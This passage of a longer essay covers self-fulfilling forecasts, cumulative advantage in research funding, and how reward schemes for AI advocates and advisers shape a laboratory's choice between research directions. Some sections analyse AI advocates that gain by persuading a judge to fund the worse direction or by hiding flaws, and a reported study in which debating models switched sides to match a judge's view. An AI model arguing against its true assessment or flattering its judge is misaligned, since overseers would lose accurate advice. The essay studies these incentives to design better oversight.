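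*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) notes that a fixed point always exists if f is continuous. There is exactly one fixed point if the slope of f stays below some number less than 1, so that any change in the forecast produces a smaller change in the outcome. The slope here is 0.50, so 0.20 is the only accurate forecast for A.

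This forecast can be accurate and still be a poor one to act on. Under the same rule, B's success rate is 0.20 + 0.60p, with a fixed point of 0.50. An adviser who announced 20% for A and 50% for B would be right about both. But the laboratory would then leave 30% of its budget unspent and expect 0.70 successes, fewer than if it had mistakenly given everything to A.

Support does not always follow a forecast so smoothly. Funders may ignore a direction that looks doubtful and rush to one that looks likely to succeed. Oesterheld and colleagues give an S-shaped function for a similar case, in which a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run and its readers decide whether to withdraw their money:

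f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so all three forecasts are fixed points. If the same function described a research direction, a forecast of 10% would keep funders away, and the direction would then have a 10% chance of success. A forecast of 60% or 90% would also be accurate, because it would attract enough support to give the direction that chance of success.

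The fixed point at 0.6 is a tipping point. If the adviser starts with a forecast of 0.50, the success rate is 0.476. A forecast of 0.476 leads to 0.446, and the forecasts continue down to 0.10. Starting at 0.70 leads to 0.718, then 0.738, and eventually 0.90. An adviser who started at 0.59 would therefore end at 0.10 and one who started at 0.61 would end at 0.90, both with an excellent record, though hardly anyone could judge a research proposal finely enough to choose between those two starting forecasts.

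*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a founder asks an AI system how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer, and each of the forecasts 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would come true if the system gave it, though 0.8 only precariously. Heitzig argues that a system that picks one of these numbers makes a decision about the founder's future on grounds that were not in her question.

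Heitzig proposes that the system instead report the smallest set of probabilities that remains correct whichever part of it readers act on. In a version that includes every self-fulfilling forecast, an interval for the S-shaped example would have to stretch at least from 0.1 to 0.9. Such a wide interval would be a useful warning that success depended heavily on what people did next, but the laboratory would still have to decide whether success was worth the money.

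### What accuracy cannot show

People once doubted that public forecasts of social events could be accurate. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the doubt to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that people's reactions to an economic forecast can make it false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that accurate public forecasts can exist, but they did not show how to find them.

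Perdomo shows that a learning algorithm can efficiently find calibrated forecasts, even when outcomes respond abruptly to the forecasts. Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as predicted, so that events given a 20% chance, for example, happen 20% of the time. Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts can have the worst possible performative risk.

In his example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is exactly right, but choosing at random between 50% and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated. The average squared error is then about 0.25, because the event is about as unpredictable as a coin toss. A forecast of 0% or 100% would reduce the error to 0.01 by making the event nearly impossible or nearly certain.

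Those two forecasts have the same error, but if the event is the success of a research direction, one makes failure almost certain and the other makes success almost certain. The same is true of the S-shaped function, where the forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an average squared error of 0.09. Neither calibration nor a low error can show which future was worth choosing. Judging that requires a measure of how good the outcomes are and some knowledge of the outcomes the other forecasts would have caused.

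Better algorithms do not solve this problem. *Performative Prediction* guaranteed stability only under fairly strict conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that without them a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute, but it also shows that a large class of standard learning algorithms becomes stable without any such conditions. Stability is therefore becoming easier to achieve, which makes it even weaker evidence that somebody chose well.

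### A medical parallel

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical case that closely parallels the judge's mistake. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, so it uses a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only the patients with the best prospects. These patients have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who would have benefited most.

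Those patients now die sooner, as the model predicted. The survival gap between the two groups grows, and the model appears to distinguish them at least as well as before. Like the judge, the hospital gives its resources to the cases with the best expected results instead of those where the resources make the most difference.

In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models of this kind without assuming unusually large treatment effects. A model's apparent performance can also improve because patients benefit. If the hospital had previously treated nobody, treating the patients with slow-growing tumours could have widened the same gap by helping them. Interpreting the improvement therefore requires knowing what the hospital was doing before.

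The same paper proves that, under its assumptions, if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, then using it changed no treatment that affected the outcome. The forecast of 0.20 for A is consistent with this result because it is accurate only after the laboratory acts on it. A would otherwise have succeeded 10% of the time.

Fybish and Susnjak (2026), who review 84 works in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, add that retraining a model may reinforce its errors. When a mistaken prediction leads doctors to withdraw treatment, as in the coma case, the patient's death enters the next training set as further evidence for the mistaken prediction.

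### Asking about each choice separately

An adviser could avoid some of these problems by making a conditional forecast for each direction. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that this works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of what to fund. The correct forecast of A's success rate if funded is then 0.60, whatever the adviser announces.

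Comparing the directions is still a problem, as it was with citation tools and expert review. Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast observationally correct if it is right about the choices people might make after hearing it, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the choices they would not make. Suppose the adviser says that A would succeed 60% of the time if funded, and B 50%. The laboratory funds A, and the results confirm the figure for A. The figure for B should have been 80%, but the laboratory will not find this out, because the mistake persuaded it not to fund B.

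### What the example leaves out

The judge in the example gives the whole budget to one direction. If success rose in proportion to funding, an equal split would produce success rates of 0.35 for A and 0.50 for B, and the judge would see that B was ahead. A would look better only if it received more than about 64% of the money. But an equal split would not help if each direction needed a critical mass of researchers.

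Much of the theory does not cover shared budgets. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a common version assumes each outcome depends only on the forecast for that case, and that this assumption fails in a school with limited resources, where extra help for one student can mean less for another. It also fails in the laboratory, because money given to A is not available for B.

The example also assumes that the judge knows the success rates exactly. A real judge would see only a few successes and failures, and chance results could sometimes correct the error. Suppose each direction has one project per round, and the judge switches whenever the unfunded project succeeds and the funded one fails. If the two results are independent, a judge who funds A switches with probability 0.40 × 0.20, or 8% per round. A judge who funds B switches with probability 0.20 × 0.10, or 2%. In the long run, this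 judge would fund B 80% of the time. But with three-year rounds, the average wait before leaving A would be more than 37 years, and a judge who wanted stronger evidence before switching would take longer.

Results from one laboratory may also mislead others. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study what a forecaster can learn about a population from a sample that has already reacted to the forecasts. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the forecasts while the wider population defies them. The paper reports a trade-off between changing the world and learning about it, illustrated with German records on job training for unemployed people. Similarly, a laboratory that funds A might tell the rest of the field that A succeeds 60% of the time, when groups without that funding would succeed 10% of the time.

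Nobody has measured a full set of success rates like those in the table for a real case. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how the world responded to different models. Researchers have used simulations, or real data with an assumed response added. The theory therefore shows that errors of this kind can persist, but not how often they do.

Finally, the success rates in the example never change, and researchers in one direction learn nothing from the other. In practice, B's researchers might use A's software and datasets, which would raise B's unfunded success rate and could eventually show the judge that B was promising. A's researchers would also gain experience. If that raised A's funded success rate above 0.70 and nothing else changed, A's resource effect would overtake B's, and the judge would be right to continue with A. This would not justify the original decision,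 because the same years of experience might have improved B even more.

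## Evidence that support and early popularity breed success

In 1968 Merton described how eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who already have. It is an example of cumulative advantage, in which early success or recognition brings more of the same. Researchers have since measured cumulative advantage many times, but mostly for people, papers and products, and hardly ever for whole research directions.

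The effect of early support and popularity is difficult to measure because successful scientists may just be better. Someone who wins three grants in a row might have won the second and third because of the first, or all three because of ability. Some studies avoid this problem by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with applicants who narrowly lost, assuming that luck decided between them. Others assign early success at random.

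### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, compared scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. Winning a standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to roughly one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of about 7%. The effect is probably so small partly because many losers found money elsewhere and carried on. If so, the comparison measures what an NIH grant adds to a scientist's next best source of money, rather than what would happen to a scientist with no money at all. The position of expert review in the laboratory is closer to that of the scientist with no money.

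Winning a grant seems to raise a scientist's chances of winning later ones. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied a Dutch programme that gives recent PhDs €250,000 each. The funder ranks applicants by their review scores and funds everyone above a fixed line. Applicants just above and just below the line have nearly identical scores. Over the following eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much in later grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the original award. They were also more likely to become full professors (28% versus 19%).

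Better results did not explain the extra money, as far as Bol and colleagues could measure them. Publications, citations and a combined index of the two showed no jump at the funding line, either before or after the award. If the Dutch reviewers had been judged by how many later grants their choices won, they would have seemed excellent at spotting talent, even among applicants they could barely tell apart. A judge who looked at the applicants' papers instead would have seen no visible difference from the same close decisions.

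Part of the gap arose because narrow losers were less likely to apply for a later grant. Of the narrow losers, 40% applied for the programme's mid-career grant and 10% won one. Of the narrow winners, 59% applied and 26% won. If the winners who applied had succeeded at the same rate as the losers who applied, about 15% of all narrow winners would have won. The rest of the gap could have arisen because the earlier award impressed reviewers, or because winners had used their time and money to write better proposals. Bol and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

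The Dutch effect may be unusually large. In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26% of those who had won an early grant and 15% of those who had not went on to win a later one. Near the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, and there was about a 9% chance, given the data, that the early grant had not helped at all. Most of the 11-point gap among all applicants therefore seems to reflect differences that existed before the first decision.

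A second analysis, which used a statistical model of all 109,624 applications, supported a moderate Matthew effect. It suggested that the effect arose because applicants with earlier funding applied again more often. Reviewers did not give them higher scores. Traag and colleagues could follow people only within one funder, so they missed any rejected applicant who later succeeded elsewhere.

### Rejected applicants who later did better

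There is also evidence that losing a grant can precede better work. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, followed junior scientists who applied for the NIH's standard grant between 1990 and 2005. Those who narrowly missed it published about as many papers over the next ten years as those who narrowly won. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners. The near-miss group did this with an average of $270,000 less NIH funding per person.

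These figures cover only scientists who stayed in the NIH system, and rejection drove others out. Wang and colleagues estimate that one near miss gave a junior scientist a 12.6% chance of disappearing from the system permanently. If the weaker scientists left, the remaining near-miss group would look stronger even if rejection had taught nobody anything. To test this, the researchers removed near winners from the data until both groups had lost the same share of people. They removed those with the fewest highly cited papers and the most papers overall, to make the remaining winners look as good as possible, and the near-miss group still outperformed them.

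Traag and colleagues argue that this test can fail. In a made-up example, 100 narrow winners and 100 narrow losers have the same spread of ability. Sixty of the winners apply again, regardless of ability, but only the best 30 losers do. To equalise the numbers, a researcher drops the weaker half of the 60 returning winners. The 30 who remain come roughly from the top half of the original winners, while the 30 returning losers are the top 30% of the original losers. The losers still look better, although rejection improved none of them.

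In their own data, Traag and colleagues found the near-miss advantage only among people who applied again. When they compared everyone near the cutoff, including those who never reapplied, the papers that winners and losers published after the first decision had about the same citation impact. That makes selection the more likely explanation, although some people may have learned from rejection.

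Selection of this kind could also mislead someone judging a neglected research direction. If only its most capable and stubborn supporters keep working on it, their papers may be excellent, and the judge could overestimate what the direction would achieve with ordinary researchers. So selection, as well as the resource effect, can distort a comparison between a supported direction and an unsupported one, possibly in favour of the unsupported one.

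### What more money buys

Researchers with more funding usually produce more, but not in proportion. In *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) compared the grants and publications of 12,720 researchers in Québec. In health research, those with twice as much money published about 19% more articles. If the extra money caused the extra articles, splitting one researcher's money equally between two would produce about 1.7 times as many articles.

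The size of this effect depends heavily on which researchers the analysis includes. Mongeon and colleagues repeated their analysis without statistical outliers, such as people with large grants and very few papers. In natural sciences and engineering, researchers with twice the money then published 90% more articles, rather than 25% more, and splitting a grant between two people would have produced only about 5% more articles than giving it to one. The number of highly cited articles in those fields rose more than proportionally with funding. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, found only a weak relationship among Canadian researchers, with funding accounting for at most 28% of the differences in their scientific impact. None of these comparisons is an experiment, and funders may give more money to people who would have published more anyway.

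These figures describe individuals, so they do not show that the laboratory's head should have split the eight researchers between the two directions. Each direction may still need a critical mass of researchers.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, provides the best evidence about whole areas. Quirks in the NIH's rules for turning review scores into grants gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. The researchers used this variation to estimate that an extra $10 million for an area led to between two and three additional patents by private companies. Funding therefore increased the success of something like a research direction, as measured by an outcome outside the grant system. However, the estimate is an average over many areas of biomedicine, so it does not show whether extra money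 ever led a weaker area to outperform a stronger one.

To help a research direction, funding also has to attract scientists to it. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used NIH invitations for applications on specific topics to estimate how much funding it takes to draw scientists away from what they would otherwise study. Even a small change of topic required a substantial amount. The scientists who pursued the targeted grants also seemed to be more productive than average, perhaps by enough to offset the extra cost.

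Both findings matter for the laboratory. An endorsement that attracts unusually productive people helps its direction in a way that money alone would not, and it takes those people from other work. Once they have moved, the difficulty of moving them back discourages the laboratory from reversing the decision. After three years, retraining eight citation-tool specialists might be worthwhile only if the head concluded that expert review was much better.

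### Rejected work that got a second chance

Reviewers' scores are hard to check, because funders normally see results only from the proposals they fund. Even if funded projects with high scores do no better than funded projects with low scores, reviewers may still have been right to score the rejected proposals below the cutoff for funding.

Rejected conference papers partly avoid this problem, because their authors can still publish them elsewhere. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) examined 10,625 papers rejected by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, to study how a funder with a few extra places should choose among rejected proposals. The funder could use a "golden ticket", which lets a single enthusiastic reviewer overrule the rest of the panel, or could take the rejected proposals with the highest average scores.

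Wang simulated these rules on the conference's scores and compared the citations that the selected papers later received. With extra places equal to 10% of the accepted papers, choosing by average score selected papers that ranked 6.6 percentile points higher on citations than papers drawn at random. Choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as the random draw. Wang could find citation records for only about 70% of the rejected papers and looked at average citations, so the golden ticket might still be good at finding rare breakthroughs.

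The study involved no funding, so it provides no estimate of what support would have added. ICLR had rejected all of these papers, so acceptance there cannot explain why those with higher scores did better. This suggests that the reviewers knew something about the papers' prospects. Some of the difference may still come from endorsements elsewhere, because a paper that narrowly misses one conference has a good chance of acceptance at the next.

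Reviewers can't reliably rank proposals near the funding line. Wang cites an Australian analysis in which 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out if different reviewers had scored them. The same article describes something close to a natural experiment, in which a US stimulus programme briefly gave the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute extra money. The institute funded 165 projects that its ranking would otherwise have excluded, alongside 458 that had met the usual standard. The two groups had similar citation impact per dollar. The comparison was not precise enough to prove that they were equal, but the lower-ranked projects evidently had more merit than anyone would have discovered without the extra money.

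### Songs with false rankings

In studies of grants, the winners usually receive both recognition and money. Experiments on popularity can separate the two, because a website can display a higher download count beside a song without making the song any better.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website called Music Lab, where about 14,000 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors in their world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, so the researchers could compare eight outcomes from the same starting point, whereas a laboratory that chooses one research direction sees only one outcome.

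Showing participants download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular. It also made success harder to predict, because different songs became hits in different worlds. "Lockdown", by 52metro, ranked 26th among participants who could not see the counts, but first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another. Still, the songs that ranked best among participants who saw no counts rarely did very badly, and those that ranked worst rarely did very well.

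Salganik and Watts (2008) then tested, with 12,207 participants, whether a false popularity ranking could become true because people believed it. After letting download counts build up, they showed some later visitors an inverted chart, which listed the least downloaded song as the most popular and the most downloaded as the least popular. For most songs, the false counts were self-fulfilling. Songs with falsely high counts were downloaded more, and songs with falsely low counts were downloaded less. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the inverted chart as a whole did not come true. People who saw the inverted chart also downloaded fewer songs overall.

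This experiment comes closer than any of the grant studies to showing a worse option overtaking a better one. A comparison of narrow winners and losers can't show that, because it relies on the two groups being about equally good. The inverted chart ranked weak songs above strong ones, and the order of most songs stayed distorted until the experiment ended.

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the original data, separating visitors' decisions to listen to a song from their decisions to download it. The download counts affected whether visitors listened to a song, but not whether they downloaded it after listening.

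As with the songs, popularity affects which research directions people try. Expert review could not produce results while nobody worked on it, just as songs that nobody played could not get downloads. Once played, a song got a fair hearing because the recording was the same however popular it was, but the result of trying a research direction also depends on how many people are trying it.

### Early success at random

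*Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes field experiments in which van de Rijt, Kang, Restivo and Patil gave early success to randomly chosen people and projects on four websites. They donated money to new projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, rated new product reviews as helpful, gave awards to Wikipedia editors and signed petitions. Because they chose the recipients at random, any later difference from the control group had to come from the early success.

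*Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) reports that 70% of Kickstarter projects that received a donation from the researchers attracted further donations, compared with 39% of those that did not. Of the reviews given an initial favourable rating, 90% received more, compared with 77% of the rest. Larger donations added much less than the first small one, whereas runaway success would require each gain to bring a larger one.

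Some of these effects are small. *Success breeds success in collective political behavior* repeated the petition experiment and found that people signed only slightly more often when a petition already had more signatures. Field experiments of this sort also rely on low-stakes decisions. Someone who signs a petition or gives ten dollars to a stranger's project has little reason to investigate first, whereas a funder about to spend millions might investigate rather than rely on a project's popularity.

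Recognition can improve the work as well as its reputation. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) gave an informal award called a barnstar to randomly chosen Wikipedia editors from the most productive 1%. These editors then did 60% more work than the control group and were six times as likely to receive another barnstar from somebody else. Their later contributions would have seemed to justify the award, even though they were chosen at random. The award included no money, so an endorsement may help a research direction just by encouraging the people who work on it.

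People seem to correct undeserved criticism more readily than undeserved praise. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, who randomly added one positive or one negative vote to new comments on a discussion website. Comments with the false positive vote attracted more positive votes. Comments with the false negative vote attracted more votes of both kinds, and ended up no worse than comments the researchers left alone. Readers could correct the false negative votes because reading a comment and voting takes a few seconds. Giving a rejected research direction a fair trial takes much more work.

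### AI systems as the audience

AI systems now read and select research too, and they can respond to popularity much as people do. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) adapted the Music Lab design to 1,000 AI agents, all separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent saw the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, and could choose any number of them to read in full.

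The agents chose papers one after another in ten communities of 100. In five communities, each agent saw how many earlier agents in its community had selected each paper. In the other five, the agents saw no counts. The agents without counts selected 17.3 papers each on average and covered 90 of the 114 papers between them. Those with counts selected 14.3 each on average and covered 73.

Seeing the counts also made the agents' choices more alike. On average, 80% of selections went to about 13 papers in a community with counts, compared with about 23 in a community without them. But the two groups largely agreed about which papers were most attractive. When Chupilkin ranked the papers by how often each group had selected them, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.953, where 1 would mean an identical order.

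In a second experiment, Chupilkin gave some papers a false head start. The experiment used 20 papers that had been neither favourites nor failures when agents could not see the counts, and 20 new communities of ten agents. In each community, a random half of the papers began with five selections that no agent had made, and the other half began with none. Every paper had the head start in ten of the communities. Agents selected papers 60.00% of the time with the head start and 14.45% of the time without it.

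Popularity barely changed the ranking in the first experiment but changed selection rates by 45 percentage points in the second. These results are compatible because the experiments differed in design. In the first, the early counts came from agents that already shared most of their preferences, so following the crowd mainly reinforced choices they would have made anyway. The correlation also covers all 114 papers, including some that nearly every agent chose and others that none did. The second experiment made early popularity independent of appeal and used papers of middling appeal, which agents had the least reason of their own to choose or reject.

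Some of the 45-point gap may also reflect losses by the papers without a head start, since both halves competed for the agents' attention. Five selections must have been a strong signal for the first agent in a community where most papers had none. The agents had only the abstracts and the counts, and reading a paper they had chosen would have had no downside for them. An AI judge that spent longer on each paper, or that was told the counts could be false, might rely on the counts less. Chupilkin tested one model at a low reasoning setting, so it is unclear how far the figures apply to other models.

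The experiment gives a judge who hears two AI advocates reason to be wary of evaluations made in sequence. If several AI systems evaluate the laboratory's options and can see each other's conclusions, ten endorsements of citation tools might contain little more information than the first one or two. The head would learn more from ten separate evaluations, though ten copies of the same model would still share its biases.

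### A simulated research system

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Utopia*, simulated a research community with language-model agents that choose directions, submit papers, review one another's work and compete for grants. Because the simulation records how reviewers ranked each applicant, the researchers could compare narrow winners and losers as Bol and colleagues had done. They found no detectable effect of winning on later funding, publications or citations. Over the next three simulated years, narrow winners received 1.5 units less funding than narrow losers, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.5 units less to 11.5 units more.

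Several features of the simulation make this result less surprising. Every applicant near the funding line applied again, whereas many of the Dutch losers had given up. The comparison lasted three years, while the Dutch gap was only about €40,000 after four years and kept growing until the eighth. Agents also select real papers from an archive and submit them as their own, so a grant can keep an agent active but can't improve the research it submits. The simulation therefore leaves out the most direct way support could help a research direction succeed.

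The result is still useful because funding became unequal anyway. In larger runs of the same simulation, Jin and colleagues started 5,000 agents with nearly equal funding and let them compete for ten simulated years. Funding inequality rose from about 0.04 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one agent has everything), and about half of the agents ran out of resources and left. So when a few groups hold most of a field's money, that alone is not evidence that their early wins produced their later ones. Agents were still working on all 53 available research directions at the end, so competition for funding did not eliminate variety.

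### From grants and songs to research directions

Nobody has repeated the Music Lab experiment with research directions. Doing so would mean giving several research communities the same candidate directions, endorsing different ones in each community, and waiting ten years. The existing evidence is about scientists, songs and abstracts, so applying it to research directions requires adjusting for the differences.

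Losing one grant probably does so little harm to a scientist's output because the scientist can apply to another funder or change topics. When scientists change topics, though, the direction they leave loses their work. If the people who would have worked on expert review all find good jobs in citation tools, studies of individuals will record no loss, even though no one is left working on expert review. Estimates from grant programmes may therefore understate the resource effect for directions. They may overstate it when a direction has many independent funders, since one laboratory's decision then matters little.

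The best songs in Music Lab recovered from a false ranking because some of the thousands of visitors played them regardless of their position. A visitor could find out in three minutes whether a song was good. Nobody can test a research direction that quickly, so directions should recover more slowly than songs, and some may never recover. This is an inference from the experiments, none of which measured it.

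In the Netherlands, applicants who narrowly won an early-career grant went on to receive far more funding than those who narrowly missed it, but they had no similar lead in citations or publications. An AI advocate rewarded for the further funding its direction attracts would therefore benefit more from cumulative advantage than one rewarded for published results. Larger support could still raise citations, though, because three years of a laboratory's entire staff and computing budget is a much bigger intervention than a single early-career grant.

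In most of these studies, an early advantage made a success bigger or turned a near tie into a lasting gap, while clearly superior songs and papers usually did well with or without it. Worse work overtook better work mainly in the middle of the quality range and when researchers had planted false information. If research directions behave similarly, support affects the outcome most when two directions are close in merit. An advocate's skill at arguing is also most likely to have decided which direction got support in those cases.

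## Rewarding advocates when their direction succeeds

An advocate rewarded by outcome can gain a lot by persuading a laboratory to fund the second-best direction. In the earlier example, A succeeds 60% of the time with funding and 10% without it, while B succeeds 80% of the time with funding and 20% without it. Suppose each advocate receives 1 if its own direction produces a working system and 0 otherwise, whichever direction the judge funds.

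A's advocate then expects a reward of 0.60 if it wins the argument and 0.10 if it loses, a difference of 0.50. B's advocate expects 0.80 if it wins and 0.20 if it loses, a difference of 0.60. Both gain by persuading the judge, although the laboratory gets 0.10 fewer successes on average when A's advocate wins. If the judge asked A's advocate which direction deserved the money, an honest answer would reduce its expected reward by 0.50.

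A verdict reward of 1 for the winner and nothing for the loser makes winning worth 1 to each advocate. The outcome reward is better in one respect, because it gives B's advocate the larger stake. In examples of this kind, the advocate with the most to gain is always the one the judge should believe. This is because an advocate's gain from winning equals its direction's resource effect, and the laboratory's expected total is the 0.30 successes it would have without funding either direction, plus the resource effect of the one it funds. But A's advocate only has to compare winning with losing, and has no reason to compare its stake with B's.

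### When persuasion is costly

The difference in stakes matters only if the advocates would rather avoid the work of arguing. Suppose one more pilot analysis would raise either advocate's chance of winning by ten percentage points. The analysis would then raise the expected reward of A's advocate by 0.05 and that of B's advocate by 0.06. If each would give up 0.055 in reward to avoid the work, only B's advocate will run the analysis, but if each would give up only 0.04, both will.

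Economists often model contests by assuming that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If effort is equally hard for both advocates, B's advocate wins about 55% of the time under the outcome reward and 50% under the verdict reward. This improvement is small given that the laboratory may have to wait years to give the reward.

An AI system can write another page of argument with almost no effort, so the difficulty of arguing a weak case well may matter more than the effort of writing. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this with 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. The researchers established which side each of four language models favoured, then had the models debate one another before a weaker AI judge. All four were more persuasive when arguing for the side they favoured. An AI system assigned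 to argue for A might therefore be less persuasive if it rates B more highly.

Other results from the same experiments are less reassuring. When the models could choose a side and read a description of a judge likely to disagree with them, they often switched to the judge's side. Another model compared individual arguments without knowing which side each debater favoured, and it rated arguments against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. Nobody had trained these models to win debates, so the disadvantage could be smaller for a trained advocate.

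A judge can also make a verdict reward work better through the choice of contest rules. In Heckett and Conitzer's model, the judge can announce a random ranking of all possible pieces of evidence and then favour whichever side submits the highest-ranked piece. If one economist has 32 usable historical cases and the other has 8, and each submits one, the economist with 8 will have the top-ranked case only 20% of the time. Both economists are equally motivated to win, so their unequal chances come from how the judge's rule treats their evidence. The rule also relies on the better side already having much more evidence, which is unlikely when each direction has had a single pilot study.

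### What an outcome reward deters

Outcome rewards are much better than verdict rewards at discouraging advocates of hopeless directions. Suppose a direction succeeds 2% of the time with funding and 1% without it. Winning is worth 0.01 to its advocate under an outcome reward, compared with 1 under a verdict reward. A penalty of 0.02 for contesting the decision would make the advocate concede under the outcome reward but make almost no difference under the verdict reward.

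An outcome reward also gives an advocate a reason to improve its own proposal. If B's advocate finds a flaw in B's plan, and fixing it would raise B's success rate with funding from 80% to 85%, then mentioning the flaw once B has won raises the advocate's expected reward by 0.05. Under a verdict reward, mentioning it then gains the advocate nothing, and mentioning it before the decision might make the advocate lose the argument.

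These are good reasons to prefer an outcome reward when a laboratory has many proposals, most of them bad. They matter less once the laboratory has narrowed the list to a few decent directions, as it had with citation tools and expert review. All the remaining advocates then have a lot to gain by winning.

### An adviser who backs the favourite

The laboratory could stop assigning sides and reward an adviser with 1 if the direction it recommends succeeds. This works with A and B. The adviser expects 0.80 for recommending B and 0.60 for recommending A, so it recommends B. The scheme fails badly with two other directions, C and D.

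| Direction | Chance of success with funding | Chance of success without funding | Expected successes in total if the laboratory funds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.55 |

The adviser recommends C because its chance of success if funded is 0.90, compared with 0.70 for D. But C would probably have succeeded anyway, perhaps because other groups are already working on it. Funding adds only 0.05 to C's chances, while it would have added 0.60 to D's. By following the advice, the laboratory loses an expected 0.55 successes. The adviser still gets an excellent record, because nine in ten recommendations like C succeed, compared with only seven in ten like D.

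Assigned advocates would have had better incentives here. D's advocate gains 0.60 by winning, while C's gains only 0.05 because it will probably collect its reward even if it loses. The adviser's reward depends only on the direction it recommends, with no deduction for the 0.85 that C would have achieved without the money.

A reward for anticipating what a field will do has the same bias towards C. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the work that human research communities went on to pursue. The AI systems reached about 26% of the human level at matching the literature that the communities cited, and 18% at matching their ideas. Zhong and colleagues wanted to know whether AI systems share human researchers' taste, and the comparison is a sensible test of that. But using it to set rewards would reward a system for recommending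 whatever researchers were about to do without its help.

In practice, the unpopular proposals may not have included many neglected opportunities like D. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing their source gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that appeared in no human paper. Those experts may have had the same preferences as the rest of their field, but their ratings are some evidence that the field had not overlooked much.

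### Paying everyone on the total result

One fix is to reward every advocate and adviser for the total number of successes, whichever direction they come from. A's advocate then expects 0.80 if it wins and 0.90 if it loses, so both advocates do better if B wins. An adviser choosing between C and D expects 1.55 for recommending D and 1.00 for recommending C. Bad advice now lowers the adviser's expected reward by exactly as much as it lowers the laboratory's expected number of successes.

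A general result from Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* lies behind this repair. In their setting, a firm asks an expert to recommend an action and predict its outcome. The firm follows the recommendation, sees the result and pays the expert. It cannot base the payment on what a different action would have achieved, because it will never find out. They call a payment rule proper if the expert always maximizes its expected pay by recommending the action it thinks best and predicting honestly. They prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, under every proper rule the firm gives or sells the expert shares in its project. Each share pays a fixed amount per unit of value that the firm obtains.

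Selling the shares at rising prices reveals how well the adviser expects the project to go. Suppose the laboratory offers an adviser shares that each pay $1 per success, and charges one cent for the first share, two cents for the second, and so on. An adviser recommending B expects 0.90 successes, so each share is worth 90 cents to it and it buys about 90. They cost about $41 and should pay $81, for a profit of about $40. If it recommended A, it would buy about 80 shares and expect a profit of about $32. The adviser therefore recommends B, and the number of shares it buys shows the laboratory its forecast.

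A proper rule can reward an honest recommendation and an honest estimate of the project's expected value, but not honesty about other features of the result, such as its risk. Similarly, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) show in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that a company choosing between solar and wind energy, for example, can pay a single expert to name the option the company would prefer. This works for a broad class of preferences, including those of a company that only wants the highest expected value.

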